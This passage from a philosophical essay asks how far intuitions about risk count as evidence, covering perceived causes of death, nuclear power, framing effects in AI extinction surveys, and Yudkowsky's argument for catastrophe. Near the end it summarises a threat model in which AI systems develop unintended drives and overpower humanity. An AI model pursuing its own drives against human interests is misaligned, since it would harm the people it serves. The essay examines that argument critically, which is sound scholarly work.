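If nobody disagreed with the woman about the dam, she would not have this defeater, but their agreement might not give her much more evidence, depending on why they agreed. Earlier, a feeling with a likelihood ratio of three raised a credence of 5% to 13.6%. If three people had such feelings independently, the combined ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and the credence would rise to about 59%. If all three had the feeling because they had watched the same disaster film, the second and third feelings would add nothing.

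Agreement among experts can have a similar explanation. Weinberg and colleagues suspected that philosophy courses either teach students to have the accepted intuitions or drive out those who don't. Philosophers would then agree about Gettier cases whether or not those intuitions were accurate. The same could happen in any field that mainly attracts people already convinced that something is dangerous, or people already convinced that it isn't.

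People in every culture can agree and still be wrong. Nearly everyone who stands in a field has the impression that the ground is at rest, regardless of their language or the order in which they consider the question. But the ground is moving around the sun at about 30 kilometres a second. People share the impression because they have the same kind of body and are carried along in the same steady motion, which feels the same as being at rest.

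Agreement is better evidence of what a word means than of how risky something is. If people in 23 countries deny that a lucky guesser has knowledge, their agreement is some evidence of what they mean by "know", because a word's meaning depends on how people use it. Whether a dam will burst does not depend on how people use the word "dam", so everyone living below it could agree that it is safe and be wrong.

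## Intuitions about risk where the truth is known: causes of death and nuclear power

We can check how often people's intuitions about danger are right only when the victims have been counted. Governments publish how many people die each year of heart disease or in floods, so psychologists can compare people's impressions with those figures.

### What people thought Americans died of

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, chose 41 causes of death in the United States, from botulism, a rare kind of food poisoning, to heart disease. In one experiment, they asked 74 people to estimate how many Americans died of each cause in a year. To give a sense of scale, they told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. The first group's average estimates included these:

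| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

One group generally overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from more common causes. The other group made the same kind of mistake, with average estimates of 88 deaths a year from botulism and about 21,500 from heart disease.

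We might expect some of this even from people with no particular fears. Someone with only a vague idea of a number tends to guess somewhere in the middle, and an estimate of deaths from botulism can be too low by at most two but can be far too high.

People had a rough sense of which causes kill more. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the number of deaths by ten, the average estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the true figures in one group and 0.91 in the other (the maximum is 1). For a typical individual it was 0.66 or 0.77, depending on the group. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn against making too much of these correlations, because the causes differ so much in frequency that anyone who knows lightning kills fewer people than cancer will get a fairly high one.

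In another experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, compared pairs of causes of death. For each pair, they said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and by how much. The students chose correctly 71% of the time on average, and the League members 77%. If people are equally likely to err whichever cause is more common, 71% accuracy gives an intuition a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. Most participants could pick the more common cause when it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they were poor at estimating the size of the difference. The typical student's ratios were wrong by a factor of 22.5.

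The students' mistakes were consistent with one another. Most students thought that accidents killed more people than stroke, on average 26 times as many, and that stroke killed about 10.5 times as many as emphysema, a lung disease. Together these ratios imply that accidents killed about 276 times as many people as emphysema, and when the students compared the two directly, their average answer was 269. Stroke actually killed nearly twice as many people as all accidents combined, but only 23% of the League members got the comparison between stroke and accidents right. A student who checked her impressions against one another, and then against the League members', would have found little sign of error.

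The estimates also depended on the example people were given. The group told of 50,000 road deaths gave higher average estimates than the other group for 34 of the 41 causes. The starting figure changed how common people thought a danger was, unlike in the disease problem, where the wording affected which risk they preferred.

### Whether the news is to blame

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In 184 days of the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, they found reports of 36 deaths from tornadoes and none from diabetes, which killed about 39,000 Americans a year. Homicides appeared 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common. The participants seemed to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes like tornadoes and underestimate deaths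 from undramatic ones like diabetes. In a further experiment, the researchers explained these suspected sources of error and asked people to avoid them, but this didn't correct the errors.

This explanation, which many textbooks repeat, has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 figures together with similar surveys from Germany and Switzerland. The media in all three countries gave too much space to dramatic deaths, but only the Americans of the 1970s reliably ranked dramatic causes too high and undramatic ones too low. With the three surveys combined, the results were about seven times more probable if drama made no difference to people's errors than if it did. The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances was a better predictor of which causes they thought common.

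The later surveys had only 45 and 85 participants, and Pachur compared rankings, so he could have missed exaggerations that left the order unchanged. Still, people seem able to discount some of what they see on television, so telling someone that she thinks a danger is common only because she saw it there is a weaker undercutting defeater than it sounds. Her acquaintances can mislead her too, because they are few and may not be typical.

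### The technology people dread

In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by how risky they were. Students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power first, while a group of professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth and X-rays seventh. *The perception gap* (2012), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes much the same disagreement. Most radiation experts consider nuclear power and nuclear waste less risky than the public does, and medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas, more risky.

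Students and League members called nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, even though they gave it the lowest estimate of deaths in an ordinary year. Their ranking was therefore not simply an overestimate of how many people nuclear power kills. When the researchers asked about an especially disastrous year, many expected tens of thousands of deaths or more.

Slovic and his colleagues traced the difference to two groups of characteristics. The first, which they called dread, includes lack of control, potential for catastrophe and unfair distribution of the danger. The second, unfamiliarity, includes being new, hard to observe and slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored very high on both. Laypeople's sense of risk correlated mainly with dread, while the experts' ratings followed deaths per year.

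The record of deaths so far supports the experts. Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths for each terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima. Estimates of the toll from Chernobyl vary widely, but not enough to close that gap. The record is weaker evidence about the probability of an accident much worse than Chernobyl, and such an accident is part of what people dread.

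### When liking something makes it seem safe

People tend to think a technology they like is both safe and useful, and one they dislike is dangerous and useless. In reality, high risks more often come with high benefits, because society tends to forbid things that are dangerous and do little good. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) suggest that people base both judgments on an overall good or bad feeling, which they call the affect heuristic.

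In their first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half had only about five seconds for each answer, which left little time to weigh pros and cons, while the rest could take as long as they liked. For a typical item, the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it.

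In the second experiment, some American students read a short text saying that nuclear power had a good safety record and strict federal oversight. The text did not mention any benefits. Their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Apparently, reading about its safety made them like the technology more, and so they thought it more useful too.

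The texts changed the intended rating only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases and in the opposite direction in 23%. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with larger samples and again found a strong negative relationship between risk and benefit. However, reading that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier.

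Hurrying strengthened the connection, which is hard to explain if readers were reasoning that a technology with a good safety record will run more reliably and so be more useful. Someone who learns that he feels sure a new reactor is safe only because he admires the technology, or that he fears it only because he dislikes the industry, has an undercutting defeater, like the gold prospector.

### Sunstein and Roeser on what feelings are for

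Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks many strong feelings about risk are errors that governments should correct. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues that frightened people think about the worst outcome and forget how improbable it is, which he calls probability neglect. He often illustrates this with an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which students said how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. When the risk was losing $20, the medians for the same chances were $1 and $18. If dread is almost as strong at 1% as at 99%, a person can't use its strength to tell which chance she faces.

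Sunstein wants officials to estimate the consequences of a policy and weigh its costs against its benefits, so that public alarm doesn't lead them to spend heavily on tiny dangers while neglecting larger ones. He accepts that people may care about more than the number of deaths, but he thinks disagreements between the public and experts often arise because the public has the facts wrong.

Sabine Roeser, a Dutch philosopher, thinks this approach overlooks the value of emotions. In *Moral Emotions and Intuitions* (2011) and later work on technology, she argues that we can grasp moral truths through emotions such as sympathy and indignation. Suppose that rock climbing and a chemical plant each kill ten people a year. The climbers chose their risk, while the plant's neighbours never agreed to theirs and receive none of the profits. Many of us feel indignant about the plant and not about the climbing.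 Roeser would say that we have noticed something important that an official who counted only deaths would miss. She accepts that emotions can be mistaken, but thinks we can reflect on them and use one to correct another, as when sympathy for the neighbours makes us less complacent about a plant that supplies our own electricity.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, took a position closer to Roeser's. They thought laypeople's views of risk were reasonable and richer than those of most technical experts. The estimates of nuclear deaths support this view, since people who expected few deaths in an ordinary year still had other reasons to object to nuclear power.

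Roeser makes a good case about whether a risk is acceptable, but how likely an accident is remains a separate question. If the same plant, with the same staff, were in a town that had voted for it, our indignation might disappear, but the chance of an explosion would not change.

Roeser's argument can extend to likelihood in one kind of case. Suppose people are indignant because the plant's managers hid a bad inspection report. Managers who hide reports probably also skip repairs, so the same dishonesty causes the indignation and makes an accident more likely. A feeling needs a common cause of this kind to be evidence about the future. But the indignation supports a prediction here only because dishonesty is connected to accidents, which we can check, and indignation about unfairness could be just as strong without that connection. So a person could accept everything Roeser says about moral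 emotions and still follow Sunstein on probabilities.

### Worldviews and the size of a danger

Dan Kahan and his colleagues think both sides of such disputes are often defending a way of life. They follow the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky in classifying people by whether they prefer a ranked society or an equal one, and whether they think people should look after themselves or be looked after by the community. Hierarchical individualists tend to dismiss environmental and technological dangers, because admitting them would invite restrictions on business. Egalitarian communitarians, who already distrust business, tend to take the same dangers seriously. Kahan calls this cultural cognition.

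In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman described a fictional scientist with excellent credentials and asked people whether he was a trustworthy expert. When he argued in his book that climate change was a serious danger, 88% of egalitarian communitarians said yes, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. People were more likely to consider him an expert when he agreed with their side, and their answers split in a similar way on nuclear waste.

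Knowledge doesn't remove the gap. In a 2012 survey of 1,540 Americans, Kahan and colleagues found that concern about climate change had almost no overall relationship with knowledge of science (a correlation of −0.05) or skill with numbers (−0.09). The two cultural groups were furthest apart among people who scored highest on these tests. An earlier experiment tested about 1,850 people, few of whom knew much about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. People with different worldviews did not differ much at first, but they divided along cultural lines after reading the same balanced information.

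This may be what happens when two people read the same essays about a new technology and come away with opposite convictions. One of them may still be right. A person who distrusts business, for example, may have noticed real misconduct that her opponent ignored. But if either of them would have felt the same whatever the industry was like, that feeling is no evidence of the risk. Kahan adds that people have little incentive to find out. One voter's opinion about nuclear waste has almost no effect on the waste, but disagreeing with her friends may hurt her a good deal.

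### A regular environment and the chance to learn it

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein admired the quick judgments of fire commanders. They expected to disagree when they wrote a paper together, but they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) concludes that an intuition is likely to be skilled only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

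The nurses who recognise sepsis meet both conditions. Researchers who questioned such nurses closely about past cases identified cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. On Kahneman and Klein's account, the nurses had learned to recognise a pattern before anyone could describe it.

How confident a person feels about an intuition does not show whether it comes from skill. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he understood each one and could predict how well the candidate would perform. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as strongly that he understood the next candidate. He and Klein say that people cannot tell skilled intuitions from unskilled ones by any inner sign, so they have to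 look at the environment and at their own history of learning from it.

For causes of death, the first condition holds because death rates change slowly, but the second mostly doesn't, because each of us knows of only a few deaths and nobody corrects our impressions. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students which of two items was more common, and by how much. The correlation between the average answers and the truth was 0.90 for English words, 0.81 for occupations and 0.69 for causes of death. People encounter thousands of words a day, fewer workers in any given job, and very few deaths.

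A nuclear plant operator may develop good intuitions about a failing pump, because pumps fail fairly often and she soon finds out whether she was right. She gets no such practice with meltdowns. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature and rain better than hail. So we can trust the operator's intuitions about the pump more than her intuitions about the chance of a catastrophe, although her knowledge of pumps is a good starting point for calculating that chance.

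People sometimes learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Early in the twentieth century, a doctor believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease and his predictions came true. People who fear a hazard can have the opposite problem. If they get a nuclear plant closed, they never learn whether it would have failed, and they may count the absence of an accident as a success.

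According to Kahneman and Klein, long-term political forecasts fail even the first condition. Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts from experts for years and found that the experts did no better than well-informed newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex to predict. That may be too strong for the near future, since some forecasters in Tetlock's later tournaments did consistently well on questions settled within about a year. But those forecasters answered many questions and learned how they had done, which nobody can do with forecasts of the end of civilisation.

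## Percentages or odds: how the form of a question changes stated AI risk

Researchers can ask people for the chance of human extinction in two ways and see whether the answers agree. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a survey that was part of the same project as a large forecasting tournament in 2022. The 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, according to a post about the tournament that Bridget Williams wrote with the Institute.

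The Institute first asked for percentages. The median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI by then. In a follow-up, the Institute showed people from the same sample ten known probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance that a tossed coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn American becomes president. People then answered by filling in the X in "a 1 in X chance". The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

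The first answer is 750,000 times the second for extinction in general, and 600,000 times for AI. With about eight billion people alive today, a 2% chance that AI kills everyone means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. An official who weighed costs against benefits, as Sunstein recommends, would treat the first risk as an emergency and spend very little on the second.

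### Why the answers fell so far

The Institute changed both the format of the answer and the examples people saw beforehand, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described a further test in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). When the researchers removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that was left. This looks like anchoring, in which a person's estimate stays close to a figure she has just seen, as happened with the estimates of causes of death. But Karger points out that people who choose the lowest number may only mean that they think the risk is very low.

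Percentages can also anchor answers. People who answer in whole percentages can't give a figure between 0 and 1%, and people who answer "1 in X" with a whole number for X can't give one between 50% and 100%. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write 1% on one form and 1 in 10 million on the other without changing her mind.

Karger suspects that people who give a low figure often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that she had to be an optimist about AI. Asked whether she put the chance of extinction at zero, she said no, maybe 15%, a figure that many people who work on AI risk would call alarming.

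*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains that people also generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%", although the probability is the same. Someone with a fixed level of worry would therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. This might explain part of the 750,000-fold drop, but hardly all of it.

Perhaps many of the participants had no settled opinion. A person who has never thought about whether humanity will survive until 2100 has to make up an answer, and she may use whatever the form of the question suggests. She may still feel confident in that answer. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a survey of 395 Americans who were fairly confident in their answers. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction were 1% over 50 years, 5% over 100 years and 20% over 500 years. The last two figures are roughly consistent,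 since a risk of 5% per century adds up to about 23% over five centuries. The 5% is also close to what the Institute's sample first said, but the two groups may only have chosen the same small, round percentage.

We can't tell from the evidence which of these three explanations is right, and all of them could be partly right. A reader of the Institute's announcement suggested experiments that would help distinguish them. Researchers could show one group the unlikely examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and show another group only common events before asking for odds. If the first group's answers stayed low, the examples would be mainly responsible, and if the second group's answers stayed low, the format would be.

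The lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which implies about a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction in any 77-year period. Humans are more widespread than most mammals, so our natural risk may be well below that. But the people who answered 1 in 15 million were estimating the risk from all causes, including nuclear war and AI, and their figure is more than a thousand times lower than the mammal rate.

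Researchers can test which format works better by asking about events whose frequency they know, such as Karger's examples of deaths from lightning and from falling fridges. In 2024, his collaborator Pavel Atanasov was running an experiment of this kind, and the first few hundred participants were more accurate with some ways of asking than with others. If that holds up, it would be a good reason to prefer the more accurate format for small probabilities in general, though extinction might still be different.

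### Whether experts would do the same

The tournament's participants were 80 experts on existential risks and related subjects and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The public's first answers, 5% for extinction and 2% for extinction caused by AI, were between those of the experts and the superforecasters.

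The experts' answers might also have collapsed if the Institute had asked for odds, but it had not tried this when Karger gave the interview in September 2024. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but a critic replied that a much smaller effect would still matter. If the superforecasters' figure fell by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, the superforecasters would put the chance of AI causing extinction at about 1 in 260,000 and the experts at about 1 in 330,000. The two groups would almost agree, and few people would find either figure alarming.

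Participants in the tournament at least had to explain their numbers and argue about them for months, though Karger says few changed their minds. Before the discussions, AI experts gave a 6% chance of extinction caused by AI and superforecasters gave 0.5%. By the end, the gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. How much the groups converged therefore depends on whether we subtract the figures or divide them. Dividing seems better if we care about how many lives are at stake, because a 1% risk is ten times as bad as a 0.1% risk, though they differ by only 0.9 points.

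In a later project, the Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and hardly converged. When the Institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including AI causing the death of at least half of humanity along with a large drop in wellbeing, the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%.

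A catastrophe within a thousand years is a different event from extinction by 2100, and much more likely, so giving them different probabilities isn't a framing effect. But people who talk about their P(doom) often don't specify the event or the period, so two people could quote 0.1% and 30% and believe the same things.

### Asking AI researchers in several ways

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) varied the wording of their questions to experts. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About half of those who answered a question on extinction estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second group estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting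 from human inability to control advanced AI. A third group answered the first question for the next 100 years only.

The median was 10% in the second group and 5% in the other two, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction. Yet the share who gave a probability of at least 10% was similar, at 47% in the first group and 51% in the second. People like to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small difference can move the median from one to the other. A gap of four percentage points between groups of this size could be due to chance. If it is real, the wording moved at least one researcher in 25 across the 10% line, a much smaller effect than in the disease problem.

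All participants also divided 100% between five possible long-run effects of very advanced AI on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%. The researchers' answers therefore hardly depended on the wording, but all four questions asked for percentages. If percentages lead people with a vague sense of a small risk to write 5%, they would do so every time, which would make the answers agree.

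The researchers can also look optimistic or worried depending on which of their answers we quote. While 68% of them thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Grace and colleagues also asked some of the participants about other people's concerns over future risks from AI, and 55% said that these came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The survey report also mentions a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 72% of whom were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where we will end up with AI. These answers are consistent, because a person can expect a good outcome and still consider a 5% chance of disaster unacceptable.

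The researchers' answers about when AI will overtake people are more clearly inconsistent. Grace and colleagues asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. But an occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

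Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and tried to think of one of the last jobs machines would take over. Imagining a robot surgeon is probably harder than agreeing that machines will one day do "every task". The gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so it resembles Knobe's picture of the disease problem, in which people have stable but conflicting intuitions.

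The form of the question also affected the answers. Some participants received three probabilities and gave a number of years for each, while others received three dates and gave a probability for each. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia also expected such machines significantly sooner than those whose first degree was from North America.

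These dates affect forecasts of catastrophe. If machines overtake people in 2047, they will have 53 years to cause a disaster before 2100, but if they do so in 2116, a forecast for 2100 leaves out the most dangerous period. A researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 may therefore depend on whether she has been thinking about tasks or jobs.

### A percentage that was not a probability

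The Forecasting Research Institute had a related problem in 2025 with its panel of AI experts, though the disputed question was about AI progress, not risk. The Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, then asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Institute's report at first presented as the probability that the average expert gave that scenario.

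Online critics objected that the chance of rapid progress and the share of people who will say it has happened are different quantities. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. If she expected the panel to be less reliable, her forecast would be further from 20%. The Institute corrected its report, which now says that the experts expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The Institute asked about the share because in 2030 it will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts, even if people still disagree about how fast progress has been.

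The critics also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and experts who expected less had no lower option. A member of the Institute's team answered that "best match" covers slower progress too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The critics were right about the percentages, but their complaint about the scenarios is harder to judge, because people disagreed about what AI could already do. Two experts who disagree about that may give the same answer but have quite different expectations.

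### What a person should give up

Someone who gives a percentage for extinction, but would have given a figure hundreds of thousands of times smaller if asked for odds, has an undercutting defeater for both numbers. It is less obvious what she should believe instead. Suppose her two answers are the public's medians, 5% and 1 in 15 million, and she thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. Her credence should then be their average, about 2.5%. If she gives the 5% only one chance in 100 of being right, her credence should still be about 1 in 2,000. So discovering that the format affects her answer doesn't entitle her to adopt the lower number. But she also can't give weight to every high number that occurs to her, or anyone could raise her credence just by suggesting one. She needs some reason to think that her 5% reflected something about the world.

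Answers can be informative even if the format affects them. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared an open question about the probability of an event with two versions of a visual scale from 0% to 100%. With either scale, fewer people answered 0%, 50% or 100%, and the difference was largest among people less skilled with numbers. But in every format the answers were related to people's actual health and health behaviour. The researchers could show this because they had data on people's health, but there are no equivalent data for human extinction.

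People's rankings of risks may be more reliable than their numbers. The public's median estimates were more than half a million times lower with odds than with percentages, but the median for extinction by AI rose only from two fifths to half of the median for extinction from any cause. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts also gave different numbers but similar ratios. Superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100 (0.38% compared with 0.074%), and the medians among experts on each subject, 3% and 0.55%, had about the same ratio.

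There is less agreement about how the other risks rank. The superforecasters considered nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, who also ranks AI first, thinks engineered pandemics are over thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. Agreement that AI ranks first may come from shared reading. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where people often discuss the danger from AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

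Lists of people's concerns don't reliably show which risks they think are most probable. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of researchers said that the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. They may have thought it the most likely scenario or the most harmful, and Grace and colleagues say the answers don't show which.

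Tournament participants who gave a higher risk for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear war. Perhaps they think the world is generally fragile, or they just use bigger numbers. In either case, their estimates for AI partly reflect something that isn't specific to AI.

Ruth could lose confidence in any figure she has quoted and still find it obvious that AI will probably end in disaster. We learn little about people like her from the survey, because the typical participant gave AI only a 2% chance of causing extinction. That participant didn't think disaster likely, and may have had no settled opinion at all. Someone who does think it likely can easily restate 60% as 3 in 5. If Ruth did this and disaster stopped seeming likely, she would have a reason to distrust her conviction. But the Institute's form would have been unfair to her, because it asked for "1 in X" with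 X a whole number, which allowed no answer between 1 in 2 and certainty.

The format of the question also can't explain why Ruth and Paul disagree, because they would answer the same question very differently. Likewise, when the concerned group and the sceptics were asked one question, they answered 25% and 0.1% respectively. Some of the gap between experts probably comes from what they have read.

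Paul has more to worry about than Ruth, because "absurd" could mean 1% or 1 in a billion. The expected loss is 80 million lives at 1% and eight at 1 in a billion. The idea would feel about as absurd to him in both cases, so he can't use that feeling to judge whether the danger is small enough to ignore.

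## Three people's convictions about AI catastrophe: Yudkowsky, Huemer and Carlsmith

Few people who answer surveys about extinction explain their figures, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, Michael Huemer and Joe Carlsmith have each written about how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and why. Yudkowsky is almost certain that one will happen, Huemer thinks it improbable, and Carlsmith noticed that he believed in the danger without feeling it. We had to guess where Ruth's and Paul's feelings came from, but we can compare these three people's convictions with the reasons they give.

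### Yudkowsky's near-certainty

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. He told a *New York Times* reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance AI was going to kill the reporter, according to *DoomsdAI*, DT Next's reprint of the *Times*'s 2025 profile.

Yudkowsky often describes AI catastrophe as obvious. Lawfare quotes a 2022 post of his that begins, "It's obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem". The alignment problem is how to give very capable AI systems goals that don't lead them to harm us. In a 2023 Time article, which Skeptic quotes, he wrote that if someone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will die, and that this is "the obvious thing that would happen".

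He also has an argument, which he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out for the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers grow AI systems more than they design them. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read the system's goals off the numbers.
2. A system that engineers grow in this way will probably end up with drives they didn't intend. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but once people were clever enough, they invented contraception.
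3. A machine far more capable than we are would follow its own drives, and we would be in the way.
4. We would lose the conflict, and we wouldn't get a second attempt.

Soares discussed the first two steps with the podcast host Spencer Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* For the third, Yudkowsky made a comparison in an interview, which the writer Cal Newport quotes in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* People who put up a skyscraper where there was an ant heap do it because they want a skyscraper, not because they are trying to kill the ants.

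A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog objects that training an AI system differs from evolution. Engineers can look at what a system does, correct it and train it again, whereas nobody checked what our ancestors wanted as they evolved. He splits the case for catastrophe into five stages, assigns each a probability and multiplies them to get 2.6%. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replies that Yudkowsky identified this way of reasoning as a fallacy years ago. Someone who divides an outcome into enough stages, and is reluctant to give any of them a high probability, can make almost anything look improbable.

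The dispute about stages explains much of the gap between 2.6% and 99.5%. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, one after another, Yudkowsky would have to be about 99.9% sure of each to be 99.5% sure of the catastrophe. That is a lot of confidence to have in claims about machines nobody has built. But suppose survival requires five things to go right, such as researchers finding a method that works and every company using it. If each has a 35% chance, given the ones before it, our probability of surviving is about 0.5%. Yudkowsky can then reach his figure without being very sure about any single step.

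So a lot depends on which outcome a person thinks will happen unless several things prevent it. Yudkowsky thinks it is catastrophe, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it is survival. The book gives reasons for Yudkowsky's view, but when he calls the outcome obvious, he seems to be reporting how the whole situation strikes him. Another person could accept many of the same reasons and not find the outcome obvious.

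Harms partly concedes this. He says that the authors' pessimism comes from many years of looking for solutions and not finding any, and that a non-expert who finished the book as pessimistic as they are would probably be making a mistake. Much of the support for the 99.5% is therefore not in the book. A commenter on Harms's post had once asked Yudkowsky at a conference why his figure was so high. Yudkowsky talked about rockets, and the commenter didn't think this explained the figure. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he has written millions of words on the subject and that nobody should expect a short summary to convey them.

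Years of failed attempts are evidence that the alignment problem has no easy solution, because Yudkowsky and his colleagues would probably have found one. But they would also have failed if the solution was difficult and a much larger group of researchers was going to find it ten years later. Many other researchers also know of no method that would work, but are far less certain of catastrophe than Yudkowsky because they give more weight to possibilities that nobody has thought of.

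His conviction looks like what Huemer calls an inferential appearance, the sense that some premises make a conclusion certain or likely. On Huemer's principle, this gives him some justification. But he can't then count the conclusion's obviousness as a further reason, since that would be the kind of double counting Tooley worries about.

A method that demonstrably kept very capable systems under control would rebut Yudkowsky's conviction. It is harder to say what would undercut it. According to Lawfare, his pessimism has stayed the same since 2022, although AI has changed a great deal. A critic might infer that he would find catastrophe obvious whatever happened. Yudkowsky can answer that he expected AI to improve, so its progress gave him no reason to change his mind. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know which developments he would have found reassuring, preferably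 from something he wrote before they could have happened. Even if his sense of what is obvious turned out to be insensitive to the facts, that would be no reason to trust people who find it obvious that we are safe.

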